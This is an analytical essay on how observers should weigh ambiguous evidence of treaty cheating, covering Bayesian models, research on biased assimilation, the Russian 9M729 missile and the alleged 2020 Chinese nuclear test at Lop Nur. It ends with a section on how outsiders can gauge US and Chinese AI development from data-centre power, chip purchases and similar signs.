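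The figure is exactly 50% because O'Neill made a false alarm and a missed violation equally harmful, which leaves the observer indifferent about accusing at that probability of cheating. If the observer accused after every "guilty" signal from the improved indicator, no rival would gain enough from cheating to risk it. Every such signal would then be a false alarm, and the observer would have no reason to act on it. In equilibrium, the observer accuses after 62% of "guilty" signals, and the rival cheats just often enough to keep the observer indifferent. If a false alarm did twice as much harm as a missed violation and nothing else changed, the observer would put the chance of cheating at 67% after a "guilty" signal from either indicator. Better monitoring can therefore leave more doubt, as O'Neill set out to prove, but it does not always do so.

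The observer is still much better off with the improved indicator. O'Neill reports that it raises the expected benefit from 0.73 to 0.89, but the values he assigned imply a larger rise, from zero to about 0.77.

Better monitoring does not always reduce cheating either. In O'Neill's second example, the new indicator produces far fewer false alarms but hardly any more hits. The observer responds by accusing more cautiously, which cuts its false alarms from 24% to 10%. The rival expects this caution, and cheating rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both sides prefer the new system.

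The model supports the argument that a rival would not have dared to cheat, which can look like wishful thinking. The Heritage Foundation used this argument in 1978 when it doubted that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles in plain view. The same argument would have failed at Krasnoyarsk, where the Soviets built an illegal radar the height of a tall building under the path of American satellites. An observer can reasonably lower its prior probability of cheating when cheating would be easy to detect, but only as far as it has grounds to think that the rival fears detection.

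O'Neill applies the model to a flash of light that an American satellite recorded in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion over the ocean near southern Africa. Sceptics said the sea there was too rough for a test. Someone could answer that a secretive government might choose such a place because nobody would suspect it. In the model, making cheating harder always makes it less likely and should lead the observer to demand more evidence, which supports the sceptics. But this assumes that the difficulty is fixed, and a government that picks a rough sea to avoid suspicion has chosen the difficulty itself.

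### When fitting evidence to a theory goes wrong

Jervis agrees with O'Neill that people who read evidence in the light of their beliefs are not necessarily irrational. He says scientists could not work if they gave up a theory at every odd result, since most odd results come from errors in the experiment. But this habit can also lead people to reject correct evidence. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star had apparently moved, thought this unreasonable, and crossed out his first observation. He had seen Neptune, which nobody discovered for another half century. Jervis thinks people should not be quick to condemn Lalande, but he believes that officials and scholars more often err by holding on to a theory too long than by giving it up too soon.

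He is more suspicious when a person's beliefs on logically unrelated questions all support the same policy. People who supported a ban on nuclear tests tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that further testing would bring few military benefits, and that a ban would lead to other agreements. Opponents tended to reject all three beliefs. The danger of fallout has no logical connection with the military value of a new warhead, so people who judged each question only on the evidence would probably not have divided so neatly. By contrast, someone who thinks the Soviets are aggressive makes an ordinary inference when they are suspicious of a Soviet radar.

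In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis describes how this can lead to overconfidence. People interpret an event in light of their beliefs, forget that they did so, and then treat the event as independent support for those beliefs. Each new report seems to confirm their view, although someone who started with a different view would have read the same report the other way. In the experiments he cites, people gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, but only 75% of the ranges did.

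Ole Holsti's *The Belief System and National Images* (1962) is the best-known study of how a single official's beliefs about a rival shaped his reading of its behaviour. Holsti coded the public statements about the Soviet Union that John Foster Dulles made as American secretary of state in the 1950s. When Dulles thought Soviet behaviour was becoming less hostile, he attributed the change to Soviet weakness, and his low opinion of the Soviet government did not change. In 1956, when Moscow announced it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he suggested the men might go to work on more dangerous weapons.

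Dulles could have been right about any one of these cases, since weak governments do sometimes behave better because they have to. But he had a hostile explanation for both threats and concessions. If someone expects an aggressive Soviet Union to make threats when it is strong and concessions when it is weak, neither can count for much against the belief that it is aggressive. Team B protected its view of Soviet caution in the same way.

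Some errors are also useful to the people who make them. Jervis describes how the British in the 1930s overestimated the damage from each ton of German bombs by a factor of 25. The Royal Air Force owed its independence to the belief that bombing could decide wars. Supporters of conciliation could cite the estimates to argue that war would be unbearable, and their opponents could cite them to demand more aircraft. Because both sides had a use for the estimates, their agreement was poor evidence that the estimates were sound.

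### Experiments on mixed evidence

Unlike historians, psychologists can give people with different beliefs exactly the same evidence. In the classic experiment, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 undergraduates two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Supporters and opponents each found more fault with the study that contradicted them. After reading both studies, both groups said they had become more convinced of their original view.

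*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, looked harder for objections to them, and judged them to be weaker. Government analysts might show the same bias by thoroughly checking every innocent explanation of a Soviet building site but accepting hostile ones with little scrutiny.

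But Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, argue that much of this behaviour is compatible with sound updating. They imagine a supervisor who has heard from a dozen people that an employee does poor work. A thirteenth colleague then praises him. The supervisor can reasonably think the praise is probably mistaken, even though it is no less reliable than the other reports, but she should still think slightly better of the employee than before.

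They express this with a formula for estimating a quantity:

new estimate = old estimate + (report − old estimate) × old variance ÷ (old variance + report variance)

The variance measures how uncertain the old estimate or the new report is. Suppose one analyst expects a Soviet nuclear test to yield 120 kilotons and another expects 200. They then receive a seismic report of 150, with the same variance as each of their estimates. Each should move halfway towards the report, to 135 and 175, which shrinks the gap between them from 80 kilotons to 40. On a yes-or-no question such as whether the rival is cheating, the gap in percentage points may widen, as it did for the two analysts with the satellite photograph. But if both accept the same likelihood ratio, they must still move in the same direction.

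It is therefore legitimate to doubt a report that conflicts with what one already knows, but usually not to ignore it completely or to become more certain of one's original view. Gerber and Green allow exceptions for people who have reason to trust different parts of mixed evidence, and they mention that this may happen when people judge other states' intentions.

They also doubt that people's opinions often move further apart, as the 1979 experiment suggested. Its subjects reported how much their opinions had changed, but nobody measured those opinions before and after. Later researchers did, in experiments on the death penalty and on stereotypes about gay people, and found no polarization, although some other studies did find it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, from 1996, concluded that real polarization after mixed evidence happens, but infrequently. Coulson also found that people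 rated arguments according to their existing beliefs but did not polarize.

In a larger test, Gerber and Green compared annual changes in approval of the US president among Democrats and Republicans between 1953 and 1988. The changes had a correlation of 0.77, so although the two groups disagreed strongly about each president, their approval tended to rise and fall together. If voters had ignored bad news about their own party, the groups would have reacted differently to the same events. This is reassuring about people in general, but less so about officials reading satellite photographs, who may never learn what a building was for, whereas the public usually finds out whether unemployment has risen.

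### Counting the prior twice

The most important error for arms control is what Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) call "double updating" in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*. A person uses a prior belief to interpret an ambiguous signal, remembers only the interpretation, and then updates on it as if the signal had been clear. The prior therefore counts twice, as it may have for analysts who doubted the Cuban refugees' reports in 1962.

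Their worked example can be restated as an arms control dispute. Two analysts receive the same seven reports. Three point clearly to cheating and one points clearly to compliance. Each clear report has a likelihood ratio of 2 in the direction it points. The other three are equally likely whether or not the rival is cheating, so their ratio is 1 and they should not change either analyst's belief.

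| | Suspicious analyst | Trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of cheating | 75% | 25% |
| After seven reports, with sound updating | 92% | 57% |
| After seven reports, counting the prior twice | 99% | 14% |

If both analysts update soundly, they become more suspicious, because the clear reports point to cheating on balance, and the trusting one ends up thinking cheating is more likely than not. If they double-count, the suspicious analyst treats each of the three ambiguous reports as a sign of cheating, while the trusting analyst treats each as a sign of compliance. They end up 85 points apart, and the trusting analyst has moved in the wrong direction, though neither has ignored or invented a report. Fryer and colleagues prove that two people who reason this way can keep moving apart forever, becoming almost certain of opposite conclusions, if enough of the evidence is ambiguous.

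Fryer and colleagues tested the idea online with more than 600 people, who read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. Participants rated what each summary showed, and gave their own opinions before and after. People at opposite ends of the range of opinion differed by 0.8 standard deviations in how they read the same summaries. More than half moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the topics, but the spread of opinions grew significantly only on climate change. Fryer and colleagues concede that no experiment of this kind can completely rule out sound updating, because participants might have had other background beliefs that justified their readings.

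Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, used a problem closer to military intelligence. They told 255 people about two invented nations that had each tested six missiles, one succeeding once and the other four times. A missile of unknown origin then exploded successfully on the nations' border. Participants could revise their opinion of each nation's skill with missiles.

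On the simplest calculation, the probability that the stronger nation was responsible was 80%, and the group asked to estimate it gave an average answer of 78%. But when people revised their opinions of the two nations, many acted as if the stronger nation were certainly responsible. In the group that wasn't asked who was responsible, 35% of participants raised their opinion of the stronger nation and left their opinion of the weaker one unchanged. Another 12.5% raised both but raised the stronger one more, which the researchers also counted as double updating. That seems too harsh, because someone who starts with no opinion about either nation should raise the stronger one by about 3.0 percentage points and the weaker one by about 2.4.

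The larger group made a mistake that also occurs in official reports, where "probably theirs" in one document becomes "theirs" in the next. Later suspicions then rest on past events that nobody established. The inference that Moscow had supplied the yellow rain toxins relied on a step of this kind.

Researchers have also tested for double standards by changing who performs an action. In the 1960s the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American students to rate actions that both the United States and the Soviet Union had taken. They rated the same kind of action more favourably when it was American. The difference could reflect prejudice, but someone with good grounds for thinking that the two governments have different aims may also reasonably read the same action differently. That person would be double counting if they then cited the action as further proof that the aims differ.

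### Which evidence leaders and agencies used

People may also reach different conclusions because they look at different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives to compare how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. She found that leaders relied heavily on their personal impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, and on actions that seemed significant given what they already believed. Intelligence agencies relied mainly on the adversary's military capabilities.

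Reagan could come to trust Mikhail Gorbachev while American agencies were still reporting a formidable Soviet arsenal, partly because he relied on personal impressions and they counted weapons. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, since a hostile leader can be charming in private, and a frightened state may build the same missiles as an aggressive one. It is sound to choose an indicator for how well it distinguishes frightened states from aggressive ones. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that leaders often relied instead on what was vivid to them, and agencies on what they had the staff and equipment to count.

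Her findings also make it harder to speak of a single "American reading" of Soviet aims, because a president, a defence secretary and the CIA might have had access to the same files but relied on different parts of them.

### Fear without bias

Hostility can grow between two states that both reason soundly. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) describes an arms race in which neither side knows whether the other is greedy or only wants security. A greedy state is more likely to build weapons, so a state has good reason to fear its rival more when it sees the rival build them. A state that only wants security can sometimes reassure its rival by not building. Weak states, and states that an arms race or war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to do this.

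A concession reassures a rival only if it gives up something of military value. Otherwise an aggressive state would make it too, and the rival learns nothing. But if the concession gives up too much, a peaceful state will not dare to make it. By this standard, the Soviet promise in 1989 to demolish the radar at Krasnoyarsk was better evidence of peaceful aims than any number of denials, though an ambitious government could also have given up a single radar without much harm.

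Kydd also questions O'Neill's defence of different priors. He finds it hard to see why greedy and peaceful states should rationally draw different conclusions about a rival from the same public information, though he accepts that they may do so for psychological reasons. In his model, differences come from private intelligence. This could explain why Washington and Moscow saw things differently, but it is less useful for explaining disputes inside Washington, where many of the officials who disagreed had read the same reports. O'Neill can answer that people also have different experience of the other side. That is plausible for someone like Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviets, but disagreements among people with similar careers, such as those involving Raymond Garthoff, would be harder to explain this way.

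Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, took part in the same SALT talks as Nitze but came away with a much milder view of Soviet aims.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, add the possibility that one side misperceives the other's action. In their basic model, a bad state always acts aggressively, while a normal state prefers peace if it expects peace in return. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is bad, and a normal rival's peaceful action looks aggressive 5% of the time. If normal rivals act peacefully, there is a 10% chance that the rival is bad and looks aggressive, and a 4.5% chance (0.9 × 0.05) that it is normal and looks aggressive. One sighting of apparent aggression therefore raises the chance that the rival is bad from 10% to 69%. An observer who then concludes that the rival is probably bad has reasoned correctly,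 but the rival will be normal in 31% of such cases.

Mistrust can also disappear quickly in this model. A bad state never acts peacefully, so a single peaceful action that the observer sees clearly proves that the rival is normal. Real governments rarely get such proof, since an aggressor can imitate most peaceful gestures. Once a normal state is frightened enough to act aggressively, its behaviour looks the same as a bad state's. The likelihood ratio of an aggressive act then falls to 1, so neither side can learn anything from watching the other build up its weapons.

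When the two states meet repeatedly, one misperception can start a long conflict, a permanent one, or a cycle of conflict and peace. Kydd had concluded that a small share of conflicts are likely to be between two states that both want only security, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that with repeated meetings, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when misperceptions become extremely rare. One reason is that a state may not know that its rival has misread it. The dispute over the shelters on American missile silos may be an example.

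### A test for bias

If an analyst updates soundly, the conclusions they might reach, weighted by how likely each one is before the evidence arrives, must average to their prior. An analyst who would become more suspicious after one result must therefore become less suspicious after the opposite result. This rule is easy to check if the right records exist. In O'Neill's example of an improved indicator, the observer starts with a 12% probability of guilt. A "guilty" signal, which occurs about 18% of the time, raises that probability to 50%, and an "innocent" signal, which occurs about 82% of the time, lowers it to 3%. The weighted average of the two results is 12%, the same as the prior.

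An analyst who would become more suspicious whatever the satellite found, or more trusting whatever it found, is biased, whether or not the rival is cheating. One way to check for this bias is to ask analysts, before a photograph or laboratory result comes in, how each possible finding would change their opinion. Jervis recommended something similar in 1968, so that officials would know when to be surprised.

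Few of the Cold War disputes left records that allow this test, but some failures are clear without them. William Burns broke the rule in 1988 when he treated doubts about verifying Soviet nuclear tests as a sign of a likely violation. Officials who claimed that pollen was part of the yellow rain weapon would hardly have counted a lack of pollen in the samples against their theory.

A second test is to give analysts a description of a building site or a seismic signal without naming the country, and ask how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. If their likelihood ratio changes when they learn that the country is the Soviet Union, they need a reason that is not already part of their prior. Knowing how the Soviets usually build radars would be a good reason, but a general belief that the Soviets cheat would not. The Office of Technology Assessment did something close to this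 when it applied the same seismic methods to American and Soviet nuclear tests. But for many kinds of evidence, removing the country's name also removes information that analysts legitimately need.

A full test of whether analysts reasoned soundly would require dated records of each analyst's prior, both probabilities in the likelihood ratio, and the posterior, all recorded as numbers before anyone knew the outcome. The analysts who tried Bayes' theorem at the CIA kept some such records, but the Reagan administration's noncompliance reports gave no such numbers. The records would also have to include odd events that the same analysts judged innocent, such as the burning gas pipelines of 1975, because accusations alone would make any group of analysts look more suspicious of the rival than it was.

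## Charges between the United States, Russia and China since 2014

The State Department still reports to Congress on foreign compliance with arms control agreements, a practice the Reagan administration began in 1984. Since 2014 the department has charged Russia with testing a banned cruise missile and suspected both Russia and China of conducting very small nuclear tests. Most of the governments that at first doubted the missile charge later accepted it. Many outside specialists remain undecided about the suspected nuclear tests.

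### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It did not limit missiles on ships or aircraft. After inspections ended in 2001, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

In July 2014 the State Department reported that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. It did not name the missile or describe the tests. Russia answered that it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and outside analysts could only guess.

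Washington released the details over the next four years. In April 2017 it said it had given Moscow the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that made the missile and its launcher. That November, a White House official identified the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how the Russians had tested it.

The treaty let both countries test naval and air-launched cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. Coats said the Russians had first fired the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and had then fired it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The long flights looked like tests of a naval missile, and the short ones like tests of a legal army missile. Together, the tests violated the treaty only if they used the same missile. Coats said they did, but the evidence for this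 remained secret.

The dispute was therefore almost entirely factual. Once the United States had named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said its range was legal. In January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow, and a general gave the range as 480 kilometres. He said the 9M729 was longer than an older, permitted missile because of its warhead and guidance, but had the same fuel tank. The United States and its main allies stayed away. Attending would have told them little about the range, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at its canister. Inspectors might have settled the dispute by measuring the fuel tank, but the two governments never agreed on such an inspection.

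Russia's change of story was better evidence than the display. If the missile was legal, Moscow could have identified it from the information Washington provided and explained it years earlier. A government hiding a violation had more reason to wait until its accuser named the weapon, although a secretive one might also have waited out of habit.

Russia's counter-charge was mainly about what counted as a prohibited launcher. It concerned the Mk 41 launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania. On ships, these launchers fire both interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly much further than 500 kilometres. American officials replied that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks, and that nobody had tested a cruise missile from them. Satellites could not confirm that the equipment was missing. Even if both sides had agreed that it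 was, they could still have argued over whether a launcher that needed only modification was already prohibited.

The NATO allies moved towards the American view in stages. In December 2017 they said the missile raised "serious concerns". By July 2018 they thought a violation was the "most plausible assessment", since Russia had given no credible answer. On 4 December 2018 they declared that Russia had violated the treaty. President Trump had already announced that he would leave it, so some allies may have agreed partly to keep the alliance together. The Dutch government's judgement is harder to explain this way, because it told its parliament in November 2018 that its own intelligence confirmed the missile's existence.

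The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on an island off California. The Pentagon said this launcher was configured differently from those in Romania. The test was legal by then and did not prove an earlier American violation, but it showed that Russia's worry about the launchers in Romania had a technical basis.

The best public evidence about the 9M729 came from its use in war. In October 2025 Reuters reported Ukrainian statements that Russia had fired the missile at Ukraine more than 20 times since August, and that one had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine is not a neutral source, and Russia might have extended the missile's range after 2019. Still, a flight two and a half times the maximum range Russia had declared is much easier to explain if the Americans were right about the missile.

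None of this establishes why Russia built the missile. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from having such missiles while its neighbours built them. Russia could have broken the treaty because it feared those neighbours or because it wanted to threaten Europe.

### What counts as a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It is not in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. According to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, China and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. As signatories, all three are still obliged not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

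Weapons laboratories may use explosives to compress plutonium as long as they do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has carried out 34 of these "subcritical" experiments since 1992. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says in its report *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty all understand the limit this way. But Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, argue that the test ban treaty contains no agreed definition and that the exact limit is hard to set. This uncertainty could matter for an experiment that releases a tiny amount of nuclear energy, but not for a nuclear explosion equal to 100 tons of TNT, which is illegal on any reading of the treaty.

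### The compliance reports

In May 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not keeping to its moratorium on nuclear testing. The State Department's 2020 report stated that Russian experiments had produced nuclear yield, but that Washington did not know how many experiments in 2019, if any, had been self-sustaining. Moscow denied the charge. The suspicion centred on Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, but the United States did not publish seismic records that would let outsiders check the claim.

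The reports were more cautious about China. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, recalls that in August 2019 the State Department thought China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before. Because that phrase also covers legal experiments, the department did not conclude that China had committed a violation. In April 2020 it expressed concern about work throughout 2019 at Lop Nur, China's test site in the western desert, citing signs that included excavation, chambers for containing explosions, and interruptions in the data from Chinese monitoring stations. Tate (2020) reported that Beijing responded angrily.

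Later satellite images showed new roads, power lines, tunnels and storage for high explosives at Lop Nur. A country preparing secret nuclear tests would need all of these, but so would one expanding its subcritical programme. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at Russia's Novaya Zemlya site and at the American site in Nevada. If the United States is complying, as Washington insists, then such construction is weak evidence that Russia and China are not.

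### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock as seismic waves. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the CTBT.

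On the day of the speech, the CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's worldwide monitoring network, stated that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question. China's ambassador in Vienna cited this as a refutation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But the CTBTO also put the network's threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT. A smaller test could easily go unrecognised, so the lack of an identified test is weak evidence that there was none.

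Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, which he said came from Lop Nur. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". WTOP reported that he used the milder phrase "probable explosion" in a speech in Geneva. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said this data alone was not enough to determine their cause.

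NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found the same signal. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But small earthquakes can look like this too, especially when only one good station records them. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The signal is therefore weak evidence of an explosion, which need not have been nuclear. Yeaw argued that the signal came from a single blast and was not typical of mining, where engineers usually set off explosives in sequence.

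The location was also in doubt. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, and the Deep Cuts Commission both note that the network's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from the test site, whereas SWP places the event beneath the site. NORSAR cautioned that there was too little data to locate the event precisely.

SWP's analysts see the double signal as a further sign of a decoupled test, because the cavity might have collapsed 12 seconds after the explosion. Both signals should then have come from the same place, but the CTBTO's coordinates for them are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Location errors might be large enough to explain the gap, but then the coordinates would neither rule out Lop Nur nor support a collapse there.

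### How large was it?

The estimated size of the supposed test depends on how well the Chinese muffled it. Osugi reports a NORSAR estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT if the explosion was not muffled. Liang cites an American study that found muffling reduces the seismic signal by a maximum factor of 70 in salt and 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, gives a factor of 5 to 10 for chemical explosions in tunnel-shaped cavities.

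| Setting | Reduction in the signal | Yield that fits the signal |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 times | 15–150 tonnes |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 1,050 tonnes |

Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suited to decoupling because Lop Nur is a salt lake, but Liang notes that China conducted its earlier tests there in granite and other rock.

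SWP starts from an American estimate of 10 tons and multiplies it by 20 to 40 to account for muffling, which gives 200 to 400 tons. It then reasons that so large an explosion was probably nuclear, since legal experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This comes close to counting the suspicion of a nuclear test twice, because that suspicion is also the main reason to think the Chinese muffled the explosion. Without muffling, the estimate remains 10 tons, an amount of chemical explosive that a mine might use.

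Kitov compared the network's recordings with those of known earlier events to find events that its routine processing had missed. In a region roughly 750 kilometres across, he found 30 over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that they came from mining and other industry. The event in the American charge, at 09:18, fits this pattern, but a test crew would probably also work by day. His results show that small events are common in the region, but they do not show that this one was not a test.

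Other checks were no more decisive. Rodgers and Bermudez saw no significant change between satellite images of the northern tunnels taken on 26 March and 25 June 2020, but China could have used another part of the site. Nobody has announced finding radioactive gas. Kitov thinks a test in hard rock would probably leak some, so the lack of a reported detection counts somewhat against the charge, though less if China contained the explosion well.

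### Motives and secret evidence

The specialists who took the charge seriously relied heavily on motive. China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States, and it was enlarging its arsenal and possibly developing low-yield weapons. Those are good reasons to consider the charge more likely before examining the physical evidence. But SWP also counted Beijing's failure to give a convincing explanation against Beijing, even though a complying government might have no explanation for a faint tremor in the desert six years earlier.

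China's refusals are slightly more informative. Yeaw said China had rejected seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own test site, and SWP says both China and Russia declined an American invitation to observe in Nevada. A government that is cheating is more likely to refuse, but China has long been secretive about its nuclear forces and might have refused anyway.

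Beijing in turn judged the charge by its beliefs about American motives. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. A Chinese spokesman called the charge a pretext for resuming American tests. The charge may have served that purpose and still been true. Russia's defence minister had already responded to Trump's announcement by proposing test preparations at Novaya Zemlya, as the spiral model would predict.

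Washington may have better evidence than it has released. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic data. UNITED24 Media, citing the Washington Post, reported in March 2026 that American agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests. If other intelligence supports that belief, officials could reasonably be more confident than NORSAR. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust those officials, as they did with the charge about Russia's 9M729 missile before 2018. The Dutch publicly confirmed the missile charge from their own sources, but no ally has yet done so for the testing charge.

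By September 2026 the two governments were discussing the matter privately. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that American officials had asked for answers on the sidelines of meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such experiments can help analysts estimate how a muffled explosion would look on a seismometer.

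Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in early October that Washington was pressing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). Kimball said a few days later that nobody had independently confirmed the charges against either China or Russia. Visitors to Lop Nur would arrive years too late to detect the short-lived radioactive gases from any test in June 2020. If China let them leave seismometers there, a future event of the same size would be much easier to locate and identify.

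## Ambiguous signs of AI development between the United States and China, 2025–2026

As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between the United States and China limits how either country develops AI. Such limits exist only as proposals, like the reference agreement that *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses. A Chinese data centre therefore cannot break a treaty as the Krasnoyarsk radar did. The two governments argue instead about American export rules, which China never agreed to, and about what the other side wants the technology for.

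### What the 2026 meetings produced

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Trade negotiators were coordinating the subject by then, so analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai expected the talks to lean towards export controls. But when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents on 20 September, the talks left out chip controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

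Xi visited Washington later that week. Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but they used different names for the dialogue. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and mentions no agreement about terms. The difference may be only branding, since the Trump administration applies its term even to computer chips. It would matter in a treaty, where "super intelligence" could mean only the most advanced systems.

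By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This arrangement is narrower than the Standing Consultative Commission, where a government could ask about something odd the other side had built.

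Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). In September he had wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Bessent described a more specific agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would cover far less.

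The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against its risks and keep it under human control. It mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. The three versions don't contradict one another, because a government can leave things out of a summary. But if Washington later accused China of fielding an autonomous weapon, Beijing could answer that it had promised nothing in writing, just as Brezhnev had made no written promise about mobile missiles in 1972.

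*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue does not commit either government to slowing down. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

### What an outsider can see

Because there is no treaty to violate, an explanation counts as innocent here if it involves neither evading export rules nor secretly trying to gain a decisive lead. Most of the visible signs have several innocent explanations.

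| Sign | What it can reveal | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Location, size and speed of construction | Cloud services, speculation, local subsidies |
| Power and cooling | The most computing a site could support | Room for later growth, other kinds of computing |
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much compute a buyer could own | Stockpiling before a ban, resale, central invoicing |
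| Cloud rental | Compute beyond what a company owns | Lower prices, customers in the region |
| Hiring | Fields a company is entering | Staff turnover, new commercial products |
| Published models | The least a developer can do | Holding back a stronger model for safety or profit |

Power is the easiest to measure. Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment, much of it outdoors. The research group Epoch AI launched a database of large data centres in November 2025. To estimate each site's power use, its researchers measure the cooling units in satellite images, estimate how much heat they can remove, and compare the result with building permits and company statements.

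A site's power roughly determines how many chips it can run. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that to 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100s. But the cooling units show only what the site could support, not whether anyone has installed the chips, which generation they are, or whether they are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions.

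Finding an unannounced site is harder than measuring a known one. Epoch estimated that its database covered only about 15% of the world's AI compute at launch. Most of the rest was in places it had not yet studied, so the gap is not evidence of secret sites. The method also works better on American sites, because American builders file public permits and talk to investors. Dewey complained of a similar imbalance with the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

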